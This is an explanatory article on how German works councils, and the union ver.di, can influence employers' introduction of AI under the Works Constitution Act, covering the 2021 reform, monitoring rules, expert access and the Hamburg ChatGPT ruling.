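# ver.di and works council codetermination over AI in German law

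## What say does a German works council have over new technology?

ver.di (Vereinte Dienstleistungsgewerkschaft, or United Services Union) is the German trade union for service workers. Its members work in public administration, hospitals, shops, banks, insurance, post and logistics, telecommunications and the media, and at the end of 2023 there were about 1.9 million of them. It belongs to the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB), an umbrella body of eight unions with some 5.7 million members in all. For years ver.di has pressed for works councils to have a binding say when employers introduce artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that case reached parliament through the DGB, whose statements are joint positions of the eight unions and not ver.di's own texts.

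Employees of a private-sector establishment elect a works council (Betriebsrat) to represent them to their employer. An establishment is roughly a single workplace, such as a warehouse or a head office, so a large company may have many councils. The rules are in the Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz, BetrVG), which the Federal Ministry of Justice has published in English as *Works Constitution Act* (2001). An establishment can have a council if it has at least five permanent employees of voting age and three of them are eligible to serve. Employees aged 16 or over vote by secret ballot, normally every four years. A workplace of 15 people elects one representative, and one of 8,000 elects 35. Public offices have staff councils (Personalräte) instead, under separate federal and state laws.

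### Union and works council

German works councils are legally independent of the unions, though the two have many ties in practice. According to IAB-Forum, the online magazine of the Federal Employment Agency's research institute, unions and employers' associations make collective agreements for whole industries and regions, while works councils represent the staff of one establishment.

The union acts for its members, bargains over pay and can call a strike. In February 2026, for example, ver.di reached a deal for public-service staff in the third round of talks with the employers. Its bargaining commission recommended acceptance, and the members then voted online (ver.di, 2026). A works council acts for all employees, whether or not they belong to the union, and it may not strike. It also may not negotiate pay or other conditions that a collective agreement normally fixes, unless that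 agreement allows it.

The council can conclude a works agreement (Betriebsvereinbarung), a binding written agreement with the employer that applies directly to everyone in the establishment. Rules on software usually take this form. *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, from the federally funded research project HUMAINE, is an annotated model of such an agreement for AI, meant also for employers and councils with a history of conflict.

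Under the Act, a union with members in an establishment may enter it to carry out the union's statutory tasks, nominate its own list of candidates for the works council and call the meeting that starts a first works council election. But ver.di cannot exercise a works council's rights itself. If it finds those rights too weak, it can bargain with individual employers for stronger ones or try to get the statute changed.

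### The ladder of rights

The Act gives the works council no general right to a say over technology. The council's influence depends on the matter, and the practical test is always what the employer may do after the council says no. For example, an insurer might plan to buy software that sorts incoming claims and assigns them to its clerks.

The council's most basic right is the right to information. The insurer must tell it about planned technical systems and working procedures and give it the necessary documents. Since 2021 the Act has explicitly included the use of AI. The insurer must inform the council in good time, so it can't wait until after the contract is signed.

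Consultation goes one step further. The employer must inform the council of a plan and discuss it, but may then decide alone, even if the council objects. The insurer has to discuss how the software will affect the clerks' work and the demands on them, early enough for objections to influence the plan. As a narrow exception, the council can demand a remedy and, failing agreement, a binding ruling if the change puts a special burden on employees and plainly contradicts established findings of ergonomics.

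Dismissals also belong near this level, although the Act classes them as codetermination. If the software leaves the insurer with too many clerks, the insurer must consult the council before each dismissal, or the notice is void. The council has a week to object to an ordinary dismissal, for instance because retraining could have saved the job. An objection does not stop the dismissal, but if the clerk sues and asks to stay on, the insurer must normally keep employing them until the case is over.

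In companies with more than twenty voting employees, the employer needs the works council's consent for hiring, transfers and changes of pay grade. The council may refuse only on six statutory grounds, including a breach of law and an unjustified disadvantage for the employee concerned. It must give written reasons within a week, and silence counts as agreement. If it refuses, the employer can ask the labour court to replace the consent, and in urgent cases can carry out the transfer provisionally. The council can therefore object to a clerk's transfer without having any say over the software that made it necessary.

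Codetermination is the works council's strongest right. It bars the employer from acting until the council agrees or a conciliation board decides. Section 87(1) of the Act lists fourteen matters subject to codetermination, including the distribution of working hours, leave schedules, principles of pay, mobile work and certain technical devices. Other sections add staff questionnaires, general criteria for assessing employees, and training where the employer's own measures have made existing skills insufficient. The council has no codetermination right over a section 87 matter to the extent that a law or collective agreement already settles it.

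For the insurer, then, nearly everything turns on whether the claims software touches one of the matters on the top rung.

### When the two sides cannot agree

Codetermination is often described as a veto, which is misleading. A council can hold a project up, but it cannot block one for good, because either side can take the dispute to the conciliation board (Einigungsstelle), a panel with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The procedure runs as follows:

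1. Employer and council negotiate. If they settle, they normally sign a works agreement and the matter is closed.
2. If they fail, either of them can call in the board. The other side need not consent.
3. The two sides choose a chair and fix the number of members. If they cannot agree even on that, the labour court decides for them.
4. The board hears both sides orally. A party gains nothing by boycotting it, since the chair and whoever turns up can rule without the absentees.
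5. The members vote, at first without the chair. On a tie they resume the discussion and vote again, this time with the chair, whose vote can then decide the matter.
6. The ruling takes the place of the missing agreement, and the employer has to carry it out.

The board must weigh the interests of the establishment against those of the employees, so it can approve the software and attach conditions, for instance on who may see the data and when the employer must delete it. Either side has two weeks to challenge the ruling in the labour court on the ground that the board exceeded its powers. After an agreement on such a matter expires, its rules continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them.

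The employer pays all the board's costs, including the fees of the chair and of any outside members, even those the council appoints. An employer in a hurry therefore has good reason to settle early. Much of a council's bargaining power probably comes from this incentive rather than from what a board would eventually decide.

If the employer switches the system on without codetermination, the council can ask the labour court to order a stop. Section 87 does not expressly provide for this claim, but the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment law, has accepted it since 1994. A teaching case from Ruhr-Universität Bochum on a breach of the rule on technical devices covers the views for and against a general claim to an injunction.

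### Section 87(1) no. 6: the lever over software

The rule in that teaching case is the sixth item on the list, and it is the main reason German works councils have any hold over software. It covers the introduction and use of technical devices "intended" to monitor the conduct or performance of employees. (The official translation has "designed"; the German is *dazu bestimmt*.)

Read literally, that wording would cover little, though it would certainly cover cameras. Mondaq's *Spying on employees in the workplace not without the works council's intervention* describes an employer that wanted video surveillance to catch whoever was stealing mail and had to approach the works council first. But few employers buy a payroll program or an email server in order to watch people, and an insurer could truthfully say that its claims software was meant for processing claims.

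The Federal Labour Court has long held that a device requires codetermination if it is suitable for monitoring employees, regardless of the employer's intent. The law firm Noerr notes in *Can the works council act as an employer?* that this departs from the wording of the statute. The legal scholars Hornung and Lurtz (2018) trace the settled case law to a decision from the mid-1970s and conclude that workplace assistance systems and other processes designed to build profiles of people will regularly require codetermination. The legal publisher Haufe explains that the rule protects employees' personality rights and their control over their own data, which a log file threatens whatever its original purpose.

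The test is broad. Haufe cites the Federal Labour Court's Facebook ruling, which concerned an employer whose company page published visitors' posts directly. Because visitors could comment there on how named employees had behaved, the decision to allow such posts required codetermination. The law-firm alliance Ius Laboris estimates that 80% of IT applications permit conclusions about their users' performance or behaviour. That figure is best taken as a practitioners' rule of thumb, though nobody on the employers' side seems to think the true share is small. Südwesttextil, a textile employers' association with no motive to exaggerate the point, accepts in its position paper *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that every AI system which makes monitoring even theoretically possible falls under no. 6, and that AI systems therefore regularly require codetermination.

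The same paper gives a counterexample, in which the Hamburg labour court denied codetermination where employees used ChatGPT in a browser through private accounts. The employer could not see who had asked what, so it could not monitor anyone through the chatbot. If the same employees had company accounts with a usage log that managers could open, the chatbot would fall under no. 6 on the usual test. The difference is the employer's access to the data, not how capable the AI is or how it affects the job. The Hamburg decision is a first-instance ruling, so other courts do not have to follow it.

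No. 6 concerns monitoring, so it gives the council no direct say over whether a system makes work duller or whether the employer will need fewer people afterwards. This limit is the starting point for the unions' complaint that the rule is too narrow. While the 2021 reform was still a bill, the research service of the federal parliament, the Bundestag (2021), observed that the Act had no express rule for other uses of digital technology, although further rights might apply in individual cases. No. 6 is also a defensive right. Noerr gives the example of electronic time recording. Once the employer has decided to introduce it, the council has a say in its form, but the council cannot use no. 6 to demand a system that the employer does not want.

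This limit matters less in practice, because a council that can delay the claims software over its log files can also ask for other things during the negotiations, such as training or a promise about jobs. The employer can refuse, and a conciliation board ruling under no. 6 could not impose a job guarantee. But an employer that wants the software soon may prefer to concede something.

Employers object that the same breadth slows them down. Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, says that no. 6 often creates significant administrative work and can delay digital projects. The federal government evidently shares some of this concern, as its reform package of 2 July 2026 promised to speed up the introduction of software, updates and AI without fundamentally questioning codetermination. The concrete proposals are to be worked out first with unions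 and employers, who will not find it easy to agree. According to the news report *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026), the DGB and the Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA) agreed on a common position on the opportunities of AI for the economy, but not on the role of codetermination.

### How many employees have a works council

All these rights depend on having a works council, and most establishments don't have one. The best figures come from the establishment panel of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), an annual representative survey of employers. Hohendanner and Kohaut (2025) report in *Tarifbindung und betriebliche Interessenvertretung* that only 7% of private-sector establishments with five or more employees had a works council in 2024. Because these were mostly large establishments, they employed 37% of the staff. The figures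 were 9% and 40% in 2019, and 12% and 49% in 1996.

Works council coverage varies widely across the industries where ver.di organises. The shares below are for establishments with at least five employees and include staff councils, which is why the figure for public administration is high.

| Industry, 2024 | Establishments with a council | Employees in them |
|---|---|---|
| Public administration | 68% | 95% |
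| Finance and insurance | 12% | 75% |
| Health and social services | 10% | 52% |
| Transport and storage | 10% | 40% |
| Information and communication | 8% | 39% |
| Retail | 5% | 17% |

Insurance clerks probably have a works council to turn to when their employer introduces new software, but shop assistants probably don't. Workplace size explains much of the difference. Across the economy, 74% of establishments with more than 200 employees have a council, compared with 2% of those with five to nine.

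The law does little to close the gap. A council is formed only if employees or a union initiate it. WSI (2026), the research institute of the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, points out that no authority can compel an election if nobody initiates one or if the employer obstructs it. Some workplaces have a round table or a staff spokesperson instead. Hohendanner and Kohaut found these arrangements far less stable than works councils, and they do not have the same codetermination rights. The Act does not cover religious communities or their charitable institutions. The two big church welfare organisations, Caritas and Diakonie, alone employ more than 1.3 million people.

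## What did ver.di press for, and what did the 2021 Act add on AI?

ver.di set out its first positions on AI in November 2018 and May 2019, two years before the Works Councils Modernisation Act (the 2021 Act). Müller (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) als Herausforderung für die Mitbestimmung*, lists them in slides for a talk in Berlin. Nadine Müller heads the union's department for innovation and good work, so this is ver.di's own account of its aims.

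Much of what ver.di demanded has little to do with works councils. The union wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, labels on chatbots, thorough testing, product liability, and a share of the profits from AI for the social security system. It also proposed shorter working hours to cushion job losses.

Four of ver.di's demands directly concerned the workplace. The union wanted employers to involve employees and their representatives as early as possible, an idea it called "good work by design". It also wanted stronger codetermination where AI affects employees' personality rights, advice on AI for works councils, and a requirement that employers assess the hazards for staff whenever they introduce AI. The 2021 Act partly met the demands for early involvement and advice but did not address the other two.

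ver.di asked for easier access to outside experts before it made its other demands, during "Work 4.0", the labour ministry's public debate on digital work. According to Müller, the ministry raised the idea in its white paper but did not carry it out sufficiently, if at all. Works councils need this help because their members, such as nurses in a hospital or clerks in an insurance office, may have to judge systems that even the vendor's engineers struggle to explain.

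ver.di also wrote ethical guidelines for AI. They cover usefulness, freedom from discrimination, explainability, data quality, job security, health and the room that employees keep for their own decisions, among other things. The union meant them as a checklist for anyone who plans, develops or buys an AI system. They bind no employer, though a works council can take them into negotiations.

In 2019 ver.di devoted its Innovation Barometer survey to the spread and effects of AI in the service sector. Müller sums up the answers as a call for stronger codetermination rights over AI and for more information and advice. The survey is not neutral evidence, since ver.di was itself demanding these rights, but it shows that the union was arguing for them well before the government had a bill.

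### How ver.di made its case

Lernende Systeme ("Learning Systems"), an AI forum at acatech, Germany's academy of engineering sciences, was one place where ver.di could argue for its aims. The union took part in the forum's working groups, including the one on work and qualification, and Müller openly classes the results as lobbying.

The forum's 2020 white paper on change management recommends that employers involve employees and their representatives from the first phase of conception and planning. It also suggests a permanent AI council with equal numbers from both sides, and agreements that cover the whole process and change as the system learns. This is close to what the unions call procedural codetermination, a right to codetermine every stage of a technology project. But the white paper is only advice, which employers can ignore.

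The labour ministry's research projects gave ver.di another way to influence the use of AI at work. In the humAIn work lab, which ran from September 2020 to August 2023, customer-service staff worked with IT specialists to improve the AI tools they used. IBM and a Deutsche Telekom service company supplied workplaces for the trials. ver.di and the employers' confederation BDA were both "transfer partners" in the project, even though they disagreed about the law at the time.

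The DGB spoke for the unions on the wording of the statute. It submitted its *Stellungnahme zu den Anträgen „Stärkung der Rechte von Interessenvertretungen“* (2020) to parliament at the end of October 2020, some weeks before the ministry presented a draft. The statement supported updating codetermination for the digital economy. Several of its demands were far older than the debate on AI. The unions had asked for procedural codetermination, for example, even before the last big reform of the Works Constitution Act in 2001.

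### From "strengthening" to "modernisation"

The labour ministry (Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales) presented its draft on 21 December 2020 under the short title *Betriebsrätestärkungsgesetz* (works council strengthening act). The federal cabinet's version, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit* (Bundesregierung, 2021), followed on 31 March 2021. Its short title replaced "strengthening" with "modernisation".

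Franz Josef Düwell, a former presiding judge at the Federal Labour Court, told parliament in his *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2021) that the government had changed the law's aim along with its title. He was thinking mainly of the cabinet's cuts to dismissal protection for employees who try to set up a works council.

The bill was mainly about that protection, not AI. The government worried that fewer and fewer employees had a works council. It cited a survey of officials from three other unions, who reported that employers had tried to obstruct 15.6% of first-time elections. The provisions on AI drew on the government's AI strategy of November 2018, in which it argued that employees are more willing to trust and accept AI when there is codetermination and works councils are involved early. Its argument was therefore partly about introducing AI smoothly. ver.di wanted early involvement too,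 but it also wanted employees to have more power over the result.

The most important change for AI concerned outside experts. The ministry's draft deemed an expert on information and communication technology necessary in all matters under section 87(1) no. 6, which gives works councils codetermination over devices suitable for monitoring employees. The cabinet version deemed an expert necessary only for AI, but it covered any question about AI that the works council has to assess to do its job.

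The change both narrowed and widened the clause. The draft would have covered an electronic time clock with no AI in it, because the clock records when people work, but the Act does not. The chatbot in the Hamburg case fell outside no. 6, so the draft would not have helped that works council. Under the Act, the council can have an expert if one of its tasks requires it to assess the chatbot.

For most works councils in 2021 this was probably a loss, since no. 6 covers a large share of business software and little of that software was AI. The restriction to AI matters less as vendors build AI into ordinary programs. In its *Kurzstellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes* (2021), the DGB welcomed the wider range of questions but objected to the restriction, partly because the bill did not define AI. The government justified the new clause by citing the growing use of AI and did not mention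 the earlier version.

It did not redo its sums either. Both versions put the cost of the bill to business at exactly 4,044,500 euros a year. The Bundesregierung arrived at the share for experts as follows:

1. Of 108,000 establishments with a works council, 52.9% had dealt with the introduction of new technology in 2016, which makes 57,132.
2. About 60% of these did not use experts, which leaves 34,279.
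3. Some 2% of that group had said the employer prevented it, and the government assumed that another 2% would use the new rule. Together that is 1,371 works councils a year.
4. Each would hire an expert for one day at 833 euros, for a total of about 1.14 million euros.

The calculation is based on new technology of every kind, which fits the ministry's draft better than a clause restricted to AI. It is still a useful guide to what the government expected, which was that little more than 1% of works councils would use the rule in a year, for one day each.

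### The hearing and the votes

The Bundestag's labour committee heard experts on 17 May 2021. The report by Deutscher Bundestag (2021) does not list ver.di among the speakers. Ver.di's position reached parliament through the DGB, whose written statement is written throughout on behalf of "the DGB and its member unions".

On AI, that joint statement reflects ver.di's own view very well. In 2021 the DGB complained that the bill offered clarifications but no binding procedural codetermination right over the whole networked process. Two years later, Müller gave ver.di's assessment of the finished Act in almost the same words. However, the 2021 text is the DGB's, and it does not show which of the eight unions pushed for which sentence.

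AI took up little of the hearing. Micha Klapp, for the DGB, said the bill went in the right direction and praised the easier access to experts, but criticised the weaker dismissal protection. Roland Wolf of the BDA complained of more regulation and new bureaucracy, and saw no fundamental modernisation. Düwell supported the rule on experts because knowledge could only help employees accept the change. In writing, Düwell also approved of the government leaving section 87(1) no. 6 unchanged, arguing that employees would stop trusting new systems if employers could escape codetermination by promising not to monitor anyone.

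The Left Party had tabled its own motion, which proposed additional codetermination rights over AI. The DGB welcomed the motion as a whole but found that even these rights did not go far enough. It also asked for the law to be evaluated after three years instead of the five the government planned. The Act took effect in June 2021, so the five years ended in June 2026.

The governing parties instead proposed amendments to lower the voting age in works council elections from 18 to 16, extend accident insurance for people working at home and bind data protection officers to secrecy about the council's deliberations.

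The Bundestag passed the bill on 21 May 2021. The Social Democrats' parliamentary group announced the vote in a press release, *Gesetz zur Stärkung von Betriebsräten beschlossen* (SPD-Fraktion, 2021), whose headline kept the word "strengthening". On the same day, Kolbe and Röspel (2021), both Social Democrats, spoke more modestly of first steps in *Betriebsräte*. Daniela Kolbe chaired the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, cleared the law on 28 May, and it took effect on 18 June.

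### What the three provisions say

*German Act to modernise works councils*, a law firm's guide for employers by Kruse and Brecklinghaus, lists three provisions on AI in the amended Works Constitution Act: sections 80(3), 90(1) no. 3 and 95(2a). None of them creates a general codetermination right over AI.

Before 2021, Section 80(3) already let a works council bring in an outside expert, but the council first had to use knowledgeable employees inside the establishment. If they were not enough, it had to show that it needed an expert for its work and agree on the details with the employer. The Act adds that an expert counts as necessary where the council must assess the introduction or use of AI to carry out its tasks, so the employer can no longer dispute the need. The two sides must still agree on who the expert is and what the expert costs.

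The same applies if the employer and works council agree on a permanent AI expert, whom the council can then call on at short notice. The federal government expected this to help employers too, because a council with an expert available can decide faster. But the council cannot insist on a permanent expert, because the employer has to agree.

Section 90(1) no. 3 requires the employer to inform and consult the works council about planned working procedures. The Act inserted the words "including the use of artificial intelligence". According to the government's reasons for the Act, employers already had this duty, and the new words only make clear that it extends to AI. Employers can therefore no longer use the excuse that AI software has nothing to do with working procedures. The works council only has a right to be informed and consulted, however, so the employer still makes the final decision.

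Under the new **Section 95(2a)**, the works council's codetermination right over selection guidelines also applies when AI is used in drawing them up. Selection guidelines are general criteria for choosing whom to hire, transfer, regrade or dismiss. The government had in mind an application that develops such criteria on its own, or within limits set by a third party such as a software vendor. An employer cannot avoid codetermination by arguing that no manager wrote the guidelines.

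The provision applies only to the guidelines, not to every use of AI in personnel decisions. The DGB doubted that employers use AI to draw up guidelines, rather than to sort applicants.

### An insurer's AI, before and after

Suppose an insurer with 800 employees in one establishment buys an AI system for its claims department. The system sorts incoming claims by difficulty, logs how long each clerk spends on them, and ranks clerks who apply for promotion. The example is realistic. Müller reports that the German insurer Ergo introduced its first AI application for checking bills in 2019, to select sickness-benefit cases for re-examination. In a 2022 survey that ver.di had analysed for the service sector, 37% of respondents in finance and insurance worked with AI.

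| Matter | Before the 2021 Act | Since the 2021 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting claims | Consultation right over new working procedures | The same right, with AI named in the text |
| Logging handling times | Codetermination right | Unchanged |
| Ranking applicants | Codetermination right over selection guidelines, with some doubt if software produced them | The right also covers guidelines made with AI |
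| Calling in an expert | Council must show the need, then agree on person and cost | Need is settled; person and cost are still open |

The works council fears that the system will sort the claims, settle the easy ones itself and leave the clerks with only hard ones all day. In 2020 the council could have demanded the plans, discussed them with the insurer and proposed a different mix of work, and it can do the same today. If the insurer hears the proposal and refuses it, the consultation right is exhausted, apart from the narrow ergonomics exception.

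The handling times give the council much more power. A log that shows how long each named clerk spends on a claim records performance, so it falls under section 87(1) no. 6. This is the council's most useful right in the example, and the 2021 Act left it unchanged. The council can demand that managers see only team averages, or that the system delete individual times after a week. It can also use these negotiations to raise the mix of claims again.

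The legal treatment of the ranking depends largely on where its criteria come from. If the personnel department decides that experience counts for 40% and test results for 60%, it has written selection guidelines, which the software then applies. The works council already had a codetermination right over those weights before 2021.

Suppose the insurer trains the system on ten years of past promotions to identify what successful applicants have in common, without setting any criteria itself. Before the Act, the insurer could have argued that nobody had drawn up any guidelines. Section 95(2a) removes that argument. The insurer could still argue that the model produces only a score for each applicant and no general criteria, and a court might agree. If the model does contain guidelines, the council can reject a weight that disadvantages part-time staff, and the insurer would have to take the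 dispute to the conciliation board.

Because the establishment has more than 500 employees, the council can also demand selection guidelines if the insurer has none. This right of initiative also existed before 2021. The guidelines matter in individual cases too, since breaching them is one of the six grounds on which a council may refuse consent to a transfer.

To negotiate about any of this, the council has to understand the system. If it had asked for an expert in 2020, the insurer could have replied that its own IT department would explain the system. The council would then have had to spend time showing why this was not enough. Today it no longer has to show this and can propose a named data scientist at a daily rate. If the insurer finds the rate too high, the two sides have to negotiate, and if they cannot agree, the council must go to the labour court.

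The insurer can also resist by denying that the system is AI. Müller notes that the term has no uniform definition. A model that learned from old claims would surely count. A sorting program that follows fixed rules, such as sending every claim above 10,000 euros to a senior clerk, probably would not, even if it changed the clerks' work just as much. For that program, the council would have to prove that it needs an expert, as it did before the Act. The Act also presumes the need for only one expert, so the council would have to prove its need for a second one on the AI system, such as a discrimination specialist to examine the ranking after the data scientist has finished.

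## Did the AI provisions fall short, as ver.di says?

ver.di's own verdict on the 2021 Act fits on one slide. In November 2023 Müller wrote that the Act "merely" made it easier for works councils to call in experts on AI. The slide adds that clarifications of the council's rights over AI are missing, above all a binding right to procedural codetermination. Read literally, that is too harsh, since the new wording in sections 90 and 95 consists of just such clarifications.

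The slide gives no reasons, but the DGB had given them in May 2021, on behalf of all its member unions, in a 55-page statement that goes through the bill clause by clause. The main replies from the employers' side are the BDA's *Belastungsmoratorium umsetzen* (2021), written for the same hearing as the DGB's statement, and *Öffentliche Anhörung des Bundestagsausschusses für Arbeit und Soziales zur betrieblichen Mitbestimmung* (2023), written for a later hearing by Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry.

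### The expert

The DGB called the rule on experts a small step in the right direction at best. It mainly objected that the council must still agree with the employer on the expert and the cost, which defeats the aim of giving councils faster access to advice.

Wenckebach, Klebe and colleagues (2021) explain the delay in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit*, a statement for the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation. If the employer withholds its agreement, the council has to ask the labour court to replace that agreement, and by the time the court rules, the matter has often resolved itself. They call this "gentle obstruction". They also argue that the council alone should choose its expert, because the choice depends on trust, like choosing a lawyer.

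Lawyers on the employers' side read the rule the same way. Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues write in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a Bitkom guide for companies, that the employer does not have to pay for the expert without an agreement or a court order.

How much this hurts the council depends on what it needs the expert for. If the insurer from the earlier example argues for three months about the data scientist's daily rate, it cannot switch on the log of handling times in the meantime, because the log needs the council's agreement. The delay therefore holds up the insurer too. But the insurer only has to consult the council about the sorting of claims, so it can wait, hold the consultation with a council that does not understand the system, and go ahead.

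It is hard to say how often employers obstruct councils' use of experts. In the survey data behind the government's cost estimate, only about 2% of the councils that had managed without an expert said the employer had prevented them from using one. That suggests open refusal was rare, but the figure does not count councils that never asked because they expected an argument.

The DGB also objected to the limit of one expert and to the missing definition of AI. It expected councils and employers to disagree about which software counts as AI, and wanted the law to cover experts on any subject instead. The BDA criticised the missing definition too, but because it left employers unable to know what they would have to pay for. The BDA wanted to keep the old test of necessity and give priority to experts from inside the company, as the Federal Labour Court had done in rulings from 1992 and 2005.

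There is some evidence, though thin, that the definition causes trouble in practice. *Künstliche Intelligenz und betriebliche Mitbestimmung* (Köhne, von Richthofen and Send, 2023) reports on an online workshop with 26 works council members and union officials in January 2022. The participants said it was often unclear what AI meant, but they could not agree on whether negotiations need a fixed definition. They also had difficulty finding suitable trainers and outside experts, which no amendment to section 80 would change. Most of them belonged to an AI network run by IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, so they were probably better informed than the average works council member.

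The BDA called the government's daily rate of 833 euros for experts unrealistic, because some who advise works councils charge up to 1,700 euros. At that rate, the government's estimate of the annual cost of experts would double to about 2.3 million euros, which is still small for a whole economy. A higher rate matters more to a small company whose works council wants an expert for several weeks.

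The unions' proposal is modelled on section 111 of the Works Constitution Act, which covers major changes to an establishment, such as a closure or the introduction of fundamentally new working methods. In such cases, the works council of a company with more than 300 employees can hire a consultant without the employer's prior agreement, and the employer pays. Since at least 2009, the DGB has asked for the same rule to apply to all experts, regardless of company size and even when there is no major change. Wenckebach and colleagues would base the fee on the usual market rate.

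The BDA answered that an employer paying for an expert must know the expert's identity, fee and subject in advance to check whether the expert is necessary. Someone does have to limit the bill when the council hires the expert and the employer pays. But section 111 already lets councils in larger companies hire an expert without prior agreement, so the unions are asking to extend an existing rule. The insurer's council may have this right today if the new system changes the claims department enough to trigger section 111, but a council in a company with 60 employees does not.

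### Consultation on planned AI

The DGB welcomed the mention of AI in section 90 but said that consultation fell well short. It argued that a council can protect employees only with rights it can take to the conciliation board.

The DGB gave two reasons why AI makes this gap more serious. First, an AI system can reorganise a whole department, which affects how many people the employer needs and what work is left for them. On these questions the council mostly has a right to be consulted. Second, AI systems keep changing after their introduction, whereas each of the council's existing rights attaches to a particular measure. The DGB doubted that such rights could keep up.

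The BDA also observed that tools and updates change all the time, but it drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that employers cannot spend months discussing each update with the council and then perhaps go to the conciliation board. It asked for a statement in the law or its official reasons that simple updates and new tools do not normally require codetermination. It also wanted deadlines for every procedure under the Act, and cited a rule in force from 1996 to 1998 that had capped one kind of negotiation at three months, including any time before the conciliation board.

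The two camps nearly agree on what the new words in section 90 do. The BDA said that the old text already covered AI systems that change how people carry out a task. Wenckebach and colleagues wrote that the additions do no harm but improve nothing. They differ on the risk, since the BDA feared that courts would read the new words as extending the council's rights. If the words only confirm an existing duty, as the government said, then ver.di's "merely" is fair for section 90.

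The duty still has some practical value. Gehrmann and colleagues advise employers that they must explain how the AI tool works and what effects it will have. But the employer only has to hand over documents it already has. If the vendor never assessed how its software would change the clerks' work, the council cannot use its right to information to make the insurer write an assessment.

European law has not closed the gap either. According to Müller's 2023 slides, the European Parliament wanted the EU's AI Act to require employers to consult when they introduce AI. The final Act only requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace (Article 26(7)). High-risk systems include those that select applicants, influence promotions or dismissals, or monitor and evaluate performance. The insurer's ranking of applicants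 would normally count as high-risk, while software that only sorts claims by difficulty probably would not.

This adds little for a German works council, because section 90 covers more kinds of AI and also requires a discussion. It could matter more where there is no works council, since the employer must inform the affected workers too. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to AI in employment.

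### Guidelines or screening?

The DGB objected to section 95(2a), arguing that employers use AI to screen people, not to draw up guidelines. This screening is called "robot recruiting" for applicants and "people analytics" for existing staff. The software makes a first selection and a human makes the final decision, because European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. The DGB therefore wanted codetermination over the use of AI in recruiting itself.

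Later descriptions of the market support the DGB on this point. Gehrmann and colleagues list tools that analyse CVs, video interviews and voices, build personality profiles, and estimate how likely an applicant is to succeed in the job and fit the company's culture. Other tools help decide whom to make redundant. All of the listed tools assess individuals, and none writes general criteria for the personnel department.

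Wenckebach and colleagues wrote that there was no gap to close, because even before the Act nobody could reasonably have believed that selection procedures with AI fell outside section 95. But an employer that has bought a scoring model may well believe that they do, and the new wording does not settle the question.

The BDA replied that councils already had extensive codetermination over selection guidelines, and that it is often almost impossible to separate AI tools from other software. It added that employers could not grant codetermination over an algorithm because vendors treat their algorithms as trade secrets. This secrecy is a real obstacle for councils, but the argument is also awkward for employers because it implies that they do not know what criteria they use to rank applicants.

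### Do the existing rights suffice?

The BDA also said in 2021 that the use of AI at work required no change to codetermination rights. Bitkom said in 2023 that the existing rules covered AI sufficiently. Its list of those rules includes the three provisions of 2021, the right to information, consultation on training, codetermination over rules of conduct, section 87(1) no. 6 on monitoring, and the rights under section 111 if AI comes with a major change.

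Whether the list is long enough depends on the purpose of codetermination over AI. Bitkom sees the purpose of no. 6 as protecting employees from surveillance, and the existing rights do much to serve that purpose. The DGB also wants councils to have a say over staffing and the content of work. Bitkom's list includes these subjects only under information and consultation. The BDA considers that correct because deciding how many people do which work is part of an employer's freedom to run its business.

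Bitkom went further and asked parliament to narrow no. 6 to cases where the employer actually uses data to monitor people. It complained that under the current test, even standard office software needs the council's agreement, because the employer could read the usage logs.

These rights can slow the adoption of AI in a single company, and the BDA's account of months of talks about an update is plausible, although it gave no figures. They have not prevented adoption overall. Bitkom put the share of companies using AI at 9% in its 2023 statement. Its 2025 survey, which the guide by Gehrmann and colleagues cites, found 36%, up from 20% a year earlier. Most German companies have no works council, so these averages cannot show whether companies with one would have adopted AI faster without it.

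### The ChatGPT case and a later ruling

The Hamburg labour court's order of 16 January 2024 (case 24 BVGa 1/24) was one of the first German decisions on AI and works councils. As Fingerle and Schubert (2024) describe the case, a global manufacturer of medical technology allowed its employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work. Use was voluntary, through private accounts and at the employees' own expense. The company published guidelines for using the tools on its intranet. The works council had not agreed to any of this and applied for a temporary injunction that would have barred the workforce from using the tools and the company from publishing the guidelines.

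The court rejected the application. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* reports that the court found no codetermination right under nos. 1, 6 or 7 of section 87(1). No. 1 covers order and conduct in the establishment but not instructions about the work itself, which would explain why guidelines on using a chatbot for work fell outside it. No. 7 covers health protection. On no. 6, Bird & Bird's *Erstes Urteil zu Rechten des Betriebsrats bei Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz* explains that the court saw no risk of surveillance because employees used the tool voluntarily and only in a browser. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) stresses that the employer provided no AI infrastructure of its own.

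Employers can cite the order as proof that the law sets sensible limits on codetermination, since no one was monitoring the employees. Unions can also cite it, because a new tool changed how people worked and the council could not stop it with any of the three rights, all of which are older than the 2021 Act. The Act's own provisions would have given the council a discussion and an expert, but no veto.

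The facts of the Hamburg case may also be less unusual than they look. A representative 2024 survey of about 9,800 employees by the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, summarised in the DGB's newsletter *einblick* (2026), found that 62% used AI at work. Among those whose use had increased over the past five years, only 49% said that their employer had officially introduced the application they relied on most. Much of the rest is probably unauthorised private use, unlike in the Hamburg case, where the employer had given permission. But a right that depends on the employer introducing a device is of limited help if employees bring in the tools themselves.

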